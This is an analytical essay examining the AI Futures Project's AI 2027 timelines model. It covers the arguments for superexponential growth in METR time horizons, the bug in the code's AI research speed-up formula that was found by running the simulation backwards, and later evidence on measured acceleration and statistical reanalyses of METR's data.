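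A commenter on Kokotajlo's post illustrated the difference with chess. Suppose we rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster has to think about each move to beat them. The rating would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then jumped to infinity. A direct measure of playing strength would have shown no such jump.

Horizons based on intrinsic difficulty need not become infinite. In a simple model, an AI that makes a fatal mistake in a fraction ε of its steps has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of completing *n* steps. That chance falls to 80% after 223 steps if ε is 0.1%, and after 2,231 steps if ε is 0.01%. Making mistakes ten times rarer lengthens the horizon tenfold, but it stays finite unless mistakes disappear.

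The AI Futures Project preferred the human-relative sense because METR's data consist of human times and because it knew of no precise measure of intrinsic difficulty that would extend to very capable AIs. This choice also suits the forecast, which defines a superhuman coder by comparison with human engineers. Its drawback, as the chess example shows, is that an infinite horizon may mean only that AIs have overtaken people, without any sudden gain in ability. The group expects no such acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its best guess is that the index will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.

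### An AI that beats people at every task length

METR's paper contains the core of the infinite-horizon argument. If an AGI succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can do, its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. The AI Futures Project applies this to effective compute. If a finite amount is enough to build such an AI, the curve must have an asymptote, a level of effective compute at which the horizon rises without limit.

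A reader of the reply questioned whether more effective compute would lead to such an AI at all. The reader thought that current models probably lack something long projects require, and that researchers may need a breakthrough whose date is very hard to predict.

The group's definition of success also includes efficiency. The AI has to finish as quickly as a typical person at the company who does similar work, and its share of the computing power set aside for automation must match the share of the company's coders that the task would occupy. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and computing power. For an AI that is better than people at long projects, the AI Futures Project considers three possible relationships between success and task length:

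- The success rate rises with length, because the AI's advantage over people grows. The 80% horizon is infinite.
- The success rate falls with length but levels off above 80%. The horizon is again infinite.
- The success rate drops below 80%, but only for extremely long tasks. The horizon is finite but enormous.

The group thinks a finite horizon is substantially less likely than an infinite one. It suggests that even a finite horizon of a million years might require superexponential growth, if other forecasting methods put superintelligence too early for an exponential trend to reach it in time. The group gives no figures for this argument, but starting from 15 minutes, a million working years is 33 doublings away, which takes about 12 years at 4.5 months each or 19 years at 7 months each. The argument would therefore convince only people who already expect superintelligence before about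 2037, or before about 2044 on the slower trend.

Lifland also imagined a company's own coders working 100 times faster. If their performance never varied, they would finish every task early and have an infinite horizon. In reality, a coder might pick an unlucky approach and run out of time even at that speed. Lifland treated the extra speed as 100 independent attempts. If an ordinary coder succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

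$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

This is above 80% when *p* exceeds about 1.6%. Lifland thought a superintelligence would eventually be more like coders sped up a million times, in which case *p* only has to exceed 1.6 in a million. He was unsure whether success would rise or fall with task length, but the exercise made him more confident that horizons would become infinite.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coders can tell when they have succeeded. It also assumes that *p* stays above the threshold however long the task is. METR's method does not guarantee this, because it times only successful attempts. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in about seven years after many mathematicians had failed. By METR's method it is a seven-year task, but hardly anyone could have done it in that time. If many very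 long tasks are like this, *p* may fall towards zero and the horizon may be finite. The commenter added that an AI with a ten-year horizon on such tasks might already be an AGI, in which case AGI would not require an infinite horizon.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the interviewer raised the same problem with METR's timings. Lifland said he preferred to define a task's length as the time a typical person would take if they kept trying until they succeeded. This removes the problem only by assuming that everyone eventually succeeds.

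### Skills that long tasks share

The second argument in the full reply develops Kokotajlo's point about skills. A person completes a months-long project by breaking it into parts and attempting them one at a time, trying again or changing the plan when an attempt fails. Planning, judging which approaches are promising and noticing mistakes are useful many times over in almost every long project. Very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which comes in many unrelated pieces. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that doubling the time horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years will take less effective compute than doubling it from one minute to two.

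Lifland told AXRP that he had struggled to state this argument in a formally sound way. But unlike the infinite-horizon argument, it gives a reason for growth to speed up well before horizons become infinite.

titotal raised an objection on LessWrong. At the model's median settings, the superexponential curve takes only about five weeks to go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years, even without AI's help with research. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and breakthroughs do not arrive on a regular schedule, so titotal asked what would make the AI so much more reliable. A person facing a much longer project might study the subject for years or find a mentor. An AI would need new training, which titotal thought would take much longer than five weeks. On the authors' view, an AI at that level already has nearly all the skills it needs, so a slight improvement is enough.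 Both forecasters' median requirements are far below 1,000 years, however, so the forecast depends more on what happens at shorter horizons.

### When the acceleration begins

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post distinguished two reasons people might have for saying that growth must be superexponential. They might know of something that will speed up the trend, or they might believe that AGI is coming and that an exponential trend could never reach it, so the trend must speed up at some point. The second belief does not justify expecting any particular horizon sooner. If a ten-year horizon is enough for a superhuman coder, learning that AGI needs an infinite one does not mean that the ten-year horizon will arrive earlier.

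The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the asymptote, but expects a more gradual change. Lifland told AXRP that this change should be visible in METR's curve of success against task length, which should become flatter (a smaller β in METR's formula) as AIs get better at long projects. If an AI's success rate on one-minute tasks stays at the same level above 80%, halving β squares its 80% horizon in minutes, so a horizon of 15 minutes becomes 225 minutes, and another halving makes it about 844 hours. The horizon approaches infinity as β approaches zero. Lifland said this flattening did not seem to be happening yet.

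His intuition was that growth becomes substantially superexponential once horizons reach weeks or months. The estimates he made without looking at their implications for *d* fit this view. With the factor of 0.93, quadrupling a one-week horizon takes about two-thirds as much effective compute as quadrupling a one-hour horizon. With the factor of 0.7, quadrupling a one-year horizon takes about 13% as much as quadrupling a one-week horizon.

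The table shows how the time to reach each forecaster's median requirement depends on when the acceleration starts. It assumes a 15-minute starting horizon and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and leaves out AI's help with research. A week is 40 working hours.

| Growth of the horizon | Jurkovic's requirement (250 hours) | Lifland's requirement (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential throughout | 45 months | 73 months |
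| Exponential up to one week, then *d* = 0.9 | 44 months | 60 months |
| Exponential up to one week, then *d* = 0.7 | 42 months | 47 months |
| *d* = 0.93 up to one week, then *d* = 0.7 | 32 months | 35 months |
| *d* = 0.9 throughout (April 2025 model) | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's two estimates together give almost the same dates as the original 0.9, although the curve has a different shape. The match depends on the mild acceleration below one week. Without it, Jurkovic's date is almost the same as on an exponential curve, because most of the doublings he requires happen before an AI's horizon reaches a week. His early date therefore depends on doublings getting easier between 15 minutes and a week, where the arguments about very long projects are weakest.

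### The 45% weight

Lifland told AXRP that he had originally thought growth was probably superexponential. But he saw little empirical support for this, and many people disagreed, so he gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight. By late 2025 the AI Futures Project thought that 45% had been too low a probability for superexponential growth, and in 2026 Lifland put it at about 90%.

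The 45% applied to a fixed factor of 0.9, while the 90% covers a wide range of factors, some very close to 1. With a factor of 0.99, for example, growth is technically superexponential, but reaching Jurkovic's requirement takes 43 months instead of 45.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how much the forecast depends on this weight. In their first reply to titotal, they wrote that someone who accepted the rest of the model but was confident that growth was not superexponential should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. The updated models gave roughly 25% to 40%.

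### The delayed start in the May 2025 update

According to titotal's reading of the code, about 90% of runs in Lifland's May 2025 update eventually became superexponential, up from 45% in his original settings. The update still made the forecast later because far fewer runs were superexponential from the start, and the date depends more on when the acceleration begins than on whether it happens.

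titotal saw no justification for the delay. The model adds AI's help with research separately, so that could not be the cause. Nor could the authors point to the faster trend since 2024, because in the delayed runs growth is still exponential at that stage. That left the claim that going from a week to a year is easier than going from an hour to a week, which titotal did not think justified a sudden switch.

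Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the case for superexponential growth is much stronger at long horizons. They thought extending the horizon from 100 to 1,000 years would be much easier than extending it from 1 to 10 days, but were less sure that going from 1 to 10 weeks would be. They did not claim that a delayed switch was exactly the right way to model this. They gave a reason why the acceleration might start late, but the specific switching points are still judgement calls.

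### Whether the model counts the recent speed-up twice

Johnson accused the authors of counting the same evidence twice. They cited the faster trend since 2024 as support for superexponential growth, but their model also assumed that AI increasingly speeds up research, which would make horizons grow faster on any curve. If AI's help explains the recent trend, the trend is not evidence for a second source of acceleration. Johnson added that in the data the authors used from the research group Epoch AI, better methods had accounted for a shrinking share of AI progress, the opposite of what the model assumed.

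Lifland answered that AI's help with research and easier doublings are separate effects, and asked Johnson for arguments against including either. His reply did not address whether the same data could support both effects. Kokotajlo had answered more directly in March, when another commenter raised a similar objection to his post. He thought AI had sped up progress by only a few per cent so far, too little to show up in the horizon data.

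The authors' median estimates support Kokotajlo. A progress multiplier of 1.1 raises the overall pace by only 5%, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time to about 6.7 months, still far above the 3.5 months in METR's recent data. Johnson's charge is stronger against the published code, which contained an error that made past research look much slower than the authors believed it had been.

The authors later decided to rely on conceptual arguments, which largely answers Johnson's objection. But titotal suspected double counting in those arguments too, because such rapid growth at very long horizons seemed to require much faster AI research, which the model already adds separately.

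## The AI research speed-up and the error in its code

The formula that converts Lifland's roughly 60 months of progress into 28 calendar months contained an error. titotal exposed it by running the simulation backwards, which gave the absurd result that AI had been slowing research down in 2022.

### How one day's progress speeds up the next

The code measures progress in "2024 months", or months at the 2024 pace. Each run begins by working out *P*, the total number of these months needed to reach a superhuman coder. If *p* is the progress made so far, the published code sets the progress multiplier to

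$$m(p) = m_0\left(\frac{m_{SC}}{m_0}\right)^{p/P}$$

Here *m*₀ is the multiplier at the start, about 1.1, and *m*_SC is the multiplier at the superhuman coder, 8.5 at Lifland's median. Equal steps of progress multiply *m* by equal factors. The pace on any day is the average of *m*, for better methods, and 1, for computing power:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{m(p)+1}{2}$$

The first day therefore adds 1.05 days of progress. This raises *p*, which raises *m* a little, so the second day adds slightly more than the first. Halfway to the superhuman coder, each day adds about two days of progress.

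titotal pointed out that the equation has an exact solution, though the code doesn't use it. For the simple version above, the calendar time to a superhuman coder is a fixed fraction of *P*:

$$T = 2P\left(1 - \frac{\ln\frac{m_{SC}+1}{m_0+1}}{\ln\frac{m_{SC}}{m_0}}\right)$$

At Lifland's medians the fraction is 0.52, which turns 60 months into 31, close to the full simulation's 28. Oddly, the multiplier depends on how far AIs have come, as a fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, and not on what they can do. AI triples the speed of research on methods after 15 months of progress if *P* is 30 months, but only after 60 if *P* is 120. A forecaster who raises the required horizon therefore also reduces how much AIs of any given ability speed up research along the way.

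The feedback greatly shortens doublings even on the curve labelled exponential. In a run with a *P* of 60 months, the first doubling takes 4.1 calendar months, and a doubling just before the superhuman coder arrives takes one month. If the loop continued, this curve too would reach infinity about 38 months after the start, but the simulation stops at month 31, so the singularity doesn't affect the forecast dates. In the superexponential case, the feedback shortens doublings that were already getting shorter, and titotal called the result "doubly squished".

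### Running the simulation backwards

The equations are not specific to 2025, so titotal used a negative time step to run the simulation backwards. In this direction, the published formula divides the speed-up multiplier by the same factor for every month of progress and can take it below 1. With Lifland's settings, this happens less than three months before the simulation's start date.

titotal used Jurkovic's settings and found a pace of around 0.6 in 2022 for both the exponential and the superexponential curve. That figure is the overall pace, which includes the constant 1 for computing power. The multiplier on methods alone must have been lower still, between about 0.2 and 0.4. Because the authors define the multiplier by comparison with research that uses no AI, a value below 1 would mean that researchers in 2022 would have got further without their AI tools.

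Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster from 2022 to 2024. The starting value of 1.1 is one plus the geometric mean of the ends of that range, 0.03 and 0.3. titotal suspected that the authors thought entering 1.1 was enough to make the model match the estimate, and overlooked what the formula implied for earlier years. titotal calculated that for the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier at the superhuman coder milestone would have to be only 1.17.

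### What the code should have calculated

titotal concluded that the equation was bad. The AI Futures Project answered that it was a bug, and that Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the speed-up, which is the multiplier minus one, and then add the one back:

$$m(p) = 1 + (m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_{SC}-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{p/P}$$

Lifland's intuition was that going from a speed-up of *X*% to 2*X*% is about equally hard for every *X*. The two formulas agree at the start and end but not in between. Halfway, the published code takes the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The intended method takes the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 and adds one, which gives 1.87. The table shows a run with Lifland's median multipliers and a *P* of 60 months.

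| Share of progress made | Multiplier (published) | Multiplier (intended) | Calendar months (published) | Calendar months (intended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 12 | 14 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 21 | 26 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 | 27 | 34 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 31 | 39 |

In this simplified run, the error made the superhuman coder arrive about eight months earlier. When the authors corrected the full simulation, Lifland's median moved by nine months.

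The authors say the error was a slip, not a change of method made after the criticism, but they admit that their write-up was too vague to prove what Lifland intended. Their best evidence is that the original code stored each multiplier with one already subtracted, which would be strange for someone who planned to interpolate the whole multiplier. I find that fairly convincing. Lifland took responsibility for missing a simple bug.

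The authors also acknowledge a smaller mistake in the appendix to their reply. The 1.1 compares the pace of research in early 2025 with research that uses no AI, but the code applied it to 2024 months, which already include some help from AI. They estimate that AI sped up research by 3% to 8% over the course of 2024, so the right starting value was between about 1.02 and 1.07. The correction changes the initial pace by a few per cent at most.

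To test the corrected formula, the authors collected guesses of the multiplier for past models from six people before they looked at the new backcast. The corrected multiplier is 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and shrinks towards 1 in earlier years, without falling below it. The authors judged that the curve matched the guesses to within their uncertainty. However, the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project, so the test shows only that the code now matches its authors' beliefs about the multiplier.

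The authors also fitted the formula to two of these guesses, 1.0008 for GPT-3 and 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extended it for 60 months. They thought the result looked good, but it depends heavily on the multiplier for GPT-3, which nobody can measure. If progress was steady between the two releases, the extended curve reaches a multiplier of about 14. If the guess for GPT-3 had been 1.005, it would reach only about 3.

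### The fit to past horizons

titotal also combined the speed-up with the growth curves and compared the result with METR's measurements. The median superexponential curve did not match the past at all, and the exponential one came closer without fitting well. titotal assumed that most of the data would still lie inside the model's 80% range, but objected that real data should not be an edge case. The authors repeated the exercise with Lifland's settings and with full simulation runs, and reached much the same verdict.

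The error made the exponential curve seem to fit past data better than it did. A horizon that doubles every 4.5 months of progress should shrink too quickly going back in time, because METR's long-run doubling time is about 7 months. But the error slowed past research to a pace of 0.6, at which 4.5 months of progress take 7.5 calendar months, and this almost cancelled the mismatch. The superexponential curve already had longer doublings in the past, and the error lengthened them further.

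GPT-2, released in February 2019, shows the size of the effect. METR's 50% horizon of 2 seconds for the model implies an 80% horizon of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The median curves give these values with Lifland's settings.

| Curve | GPT-2's 80% horizon (published code) | GPT-2's 80% horizon (corrected code) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.15 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Superexponential | 7 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

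The correction improves the superexponential curve's fit. It also improves the exponential curve's fit from 2024 onwards, but worsens it for the three earliest models. The AI Futures Project attributes the good superexponential fit largely to luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication.

### How much a backcast should count

The authors argue that backcasts are useful but should not constrain a forecast tightly. METR's trend has few points, and it combines three sets of tasks with different properties. The points before GPT-3.5 come mostly from very short tasks, and the authors think GPT-3's 80% horizon should be about zero. Trends can also change. If horizons have been growing faster since 2024, an exponential curve with the new doubling time will miss the older models, and that is no reason to reject the curve.

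This is a reasonable defence of the horizon curves, but a forecaster who expects a break with the past cannot use the past as support. The authors accept that the data are little evidence for or against superexponential growth. The case for the curves therefore depends on their conceptual arguments and their choice of a 4.5-month doubling time, which they had raised to between 5.5 and 6 months by December 2025.

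The defence does not cover the multiplier, because titotal's backcast produced an impossible value that noise in METR's data could not explain. The authors say this backcast matters more because they were not predicting a break in the trend, and they concede that running it before publication would have led them to the bug. A backcast can reveal such mistakes even when it is too weak to distinguish between growth curves.

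### Nine months and twenty-seven months

The nine-month shift comes from correcting the interpolation alone, in the original time-horizon-extension model with Lifland's settings. Lifland's median moves 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, when the model includes every correction and improvement that titotal and Johnson pointed out, plus a few smaller changes the authors thought of themselves. Together, these changes also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

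The May 2025 update moved the median to February 2029 before titotal published. That accounts for 18 of the 27 months, and the other nine match the effect of the bug. So most of the shift came from changes that Johnson's comments prompted or that Lifland made in the same update, including the delayed start of superexponential growth.

None of these corrections changes the 8.5, which remains a judgement. The next table shows how many calendar months a run with a *P* of 60 months takes for values across Lifland's 80% range.

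| Multiplier at SC | Published code | Intended method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 45 months | 49 months |
| 5.5 (Jurkovic's median) | 36 months | 42 months |
| 8.5 (Lifland's median) | 31 months | 39 months |
| 40 | 21 months | 30 months |

### Measured acceleration since publication

In April 2025 the multiplier was based on guesses. Some measurements now exist, but the easiest to collect are people's opinions of their own work. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR had reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. In its earlier experiment, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

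The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

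That index suits the question well, because the AI Futures Project does not expect it to show the acceleration that the project predicts for horizons. A faster rise should therefore reflect faster growth in effective compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, an overall pace of 2 would be about 1.8 from AI's help alone. For October 2026, 18 months after the start, the corrected formula gives 1.2 with Lifland's medians and the published code gives 1.7.

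METR's central estimate is therefore closer to the faulty curve than to the corrected one, though the low end of its range fits the corrected curve. The faulty formula still gives wrong results for the past, and the corrected formula would also give 1.8 if the superhuman coder arrived sooner than Lifland's median forecast. Either way, the evidence counts against the suspicion that the authors had invented a large speed-up.

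It is harder to say how much of the acceleration belongs in this term. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said that gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80%.

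METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but companies also use computing power to run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double that progress through labour alone, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive, but they need only become twice as productive if their computing power grows in step. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is then below 50%. The April 2025 model does not link computing power for experiments to researchers' productivity.

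Estimates of researchers' productivity give his argument some support. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half their time and AI helped with nothing else, their output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.83. He lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier put the figure at about 1.55, with low confidence.

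Both are well short of what METR's central estimate seems to need. If methods account for half of progress, as the AI 2027 model assumes, overall progress can be 1.8 times as fast only if methods improve 2.6 times as fast. Under Tadepalli's formula, labour alone could achieve that only if researchers were 5.7 times as productive. Productivity may have risen since Kwa's estimate, which used code from the second quarter of 2026. The gap would also close if experiments had more computing power, if methods accounted for more than half of progress, or if the true acceleration were below METR's central figure.

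Changes in method made without AI assistance can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's result as several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. As a rough check, the corrected formula puts the superhuman coder around February 2027 if the multiplier started at 1.1 in April 2025 and AI's help had raised the overall pace to 1.8 by October 2026. Changing the final multiplier from 8.5 to 5.5 or 40 moves that date by less than two months, but using METR's low figure of 1.3 for the pace, again with 80% due to AI, moves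 it to about April 2028.

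## Which curves the time-horizon data can tell apart

Even if AI gave researchers no help, METR's measurements would be consistent with very different timelines. titotal fitted two curves to the eleven horizons in METR's March 2025 data and found that they matched the points almost equally well. By 2030, one curve predicts an infinite horizon and the other predicts a horizon of a few months.

### Two fits to eleven points

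Both curves have three adjustable parameters. One follows AI 2027's superexponential rule, without the research speed-up. When titotal fitted it to the data, the best fit had a horizon of 9.5 minutes in April 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings take a total of 4.6 years, so the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029.

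titotal named the other curve "quadexp". Its exponent contains the square of the time:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,At^2+Bt}$$

With *t* in years, the best fit started at the same 9.5 minutes and had *A* = 0.1 and *B* = 2.17. The horizon doubles 2.17 times a year at first, or every 5.5 months, and the number of doublings per year rises by 0.2 each year. This growth is also superexponential, but a doubling in 2030 still takes almost four months, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

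| Date | AI 2027's rule, fitted | Quadexp, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 (GPT-2) | 0.7 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| April 2022 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| April 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| December 2026 | 5.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| April 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| January 2030 | infinite | 960 hours |

Over the six years of data, the curves never differ by more than about 15%. METR's error bars have usually been a factor of two in each direction, so the measurements would have to be several times more precise to show which curve fits better.

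titotal noted that both fit the past better than the curves AI 2027 actually used, and agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more elaborate than an exponential. By titotal's count, the full time-horizon-extension model has about nine parameters, and eleven points cannot pin down even three. The forecasters set most of those parameters by judgement, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which a flexible curve follows the noise in its data. But the past record could not have told them if they had chosen badly.

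### Six extrapolations of one record

titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about the future and, where necessary, a reason for ignoring some of the data. The dates show when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | Assumption | Data set aside | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling is 20% shorter, starting from the 2024–25 pace | Early AIs, as too weak to measure | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
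| AI 2027 | Superexponential with research speed-up, Jurkovic's medians | None named, but the curve misses older AIs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Everything before 2024 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Slow, steady acceleration | None | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR | Exponential at the long-run pace | None | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Recent pace, then a ceiling at 10 hours | Everything before 2024 | Never | Never |

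titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. The 10-hour ceiling was arbitrary, since any ceiling well above the existing data would fit about as well. Most of the dates fall within ten years because most of the curves assume that present trends continue, that superhuman coding is achievable soon and that METR's horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. titotal did not accept all three assumptions. The AI Futures Project agreed with this section of the critique.

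The "new normal" and METR curves are both exponential and differ only in how much past data they use. But they reach Jurkovic's requirement about four years apart and Lifland's about six years apart, so a forecaster who settles on exponential growth can still be left with most of the uncertainty.

### Four and a half months or seven

AI 2027's median doubling time of 4.5 months lies between METR's long-run figure of about 7 months and its 2024–25 figure of 3.5. titotal objected to estimating the current pace rather than the long-term trend. Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, also had periods of growth above or below its long-term trend. titotal argued that someone forecasting several years ahead needs the long-term trend, unless they say openly that they think the recent pace will last.

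At the slower pace, an exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's required time horizon 25 months later and Lifland's 41 months later. AI 2027's superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon 25 months later.

Later data support the faster pace, at least for AIs released since 2024. METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks were included. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, calculates from the new estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) takes up a large share of spending on compute. If so, a doubling time of 4.5 months could hold for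 a year or two but not for the whole decade.

Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for people who failed a task, tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. It could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could not be tested without more data from METR. A colleague of the METR researcher who wrote the January 2026 note pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no measured human time, so a consistent error in guessing their length could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

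### Four shapes that fit equally well

METR first estimates each AI's horizon and then fits a line to those estimates. A 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, does both at once using item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The method gives each AI an ability score, and gives each task a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong AIs from weak ones. Longer tasks are harder on average, but each task can be easier or harder than its length suggests.

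The author then made ability follow four different curves over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in horizons and a quadratic to accelerating growth. A power law can bend either way, and an S-curve levels off. All four predicted the results about equally well, but gave these dates for the 50% horizon:

| Shape | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
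| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Among the three curves that keep rising, the choice of curve shifts the predicted date of a one-month time horizon by at most 10 months and that of a 125-year horizon by at most 31 months. The post uses 125 years because it is a threshold from the AI Futures Project's later model. The post's intervals are also too narrow, as its author points out, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

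The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the range of values considered plausible beforehand, and updates it using the data. Here the data barely changed the prior for the date of the singularity. Someone who expected an infinite horizon in 2029, or on a much later date within the prior's range, would still expect the same date afterwards. The past record therefore neither supports nor refutes the singularity that titotal found in AI 2027's curve.

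The data were more informative about slowing growth. The author's fitted power law bent upwards, which makes the subexponential case, to which Lifland and Jurkovic gave 10%, unlikely. But this result depends on using a power law, since the S-curve fits about as well and does slow down. In the straight-line fit, horizons double every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), almost exactly the doubling time AI 2027 had chosen.

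A METR researcher objected in the comments that the analysis left out the oldest AIs, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would best fit the whole period. When the author repeated the analysis with all the data, the four curves still scored about the same, although none captured the visible bend between AIs older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and those that followed.

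### How uncertain the 80% horizon is

The same reanalysis raised a problem with AI 2027's choice of the 80% horizon. If an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for its length, its success rate across all tasks of that length will be lower, because harder tasks can reduce its chance by up to 80 percentage points, while easier ones can raise it by at most 20. Tasks of similar length can vary widely in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

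The LessWrong reanalysis gives one AI, probably Claude Opus 4.5, an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 or 6 minutes for all tasks. METR's figure was 42 minutes on its revised tasks. The author at first thought METR measured success on average tasks, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's researcher replied that its curve covers easy and hard tasks alike, and the author withdrew the claim about what METR measured.

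That still left a large gap between 42 minutes and 6 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which also averaged over all tasks but gave horizons about twice METR's for recent AIs. He suspected that the reanalysis had included too many tasks for which the human completion times were guessed. He recalled that where METR had both a guess and a measurement, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. Treating errors in the guesses as real differences in difficulty would make the tasks look more varied than they are and shorten the 80% horizon.

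METR's own method is also weak at 80%. For each AI it estimates only the 50% horizon *h* and the steepness β, and a research note by METR (2026) shows how the 80% horizon follows from them:

$$H_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours if β is 1 and about 2.5 hours if β is 0.75. Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so an AI that gets better at very long tasks can flatten it and lower its 80% horizon. METR's researcher explained in the January note that the team had added the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and had too few tasks for a more flexible curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its code for fitting these curves.

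An error that affects all AIs equally has less effect on the trend. In the reanalysis, counting all tasks instead of average ones delays the 80% crossing dates by 10 to 20 months but doesn't change the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error in human times as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, but that neither had much effect on the doubling time.

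### A curve that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data might show growth already slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, then steadily, then levels off at a ceiling. METR's original paper had put the sigmoid's midpoint far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025.

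A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The leading AIs released just before and after the fitted curve's midpoint, o3 and Grok 4, had 50% horizons of between one and a half and two hours, so the curve should level off at three to four hours.

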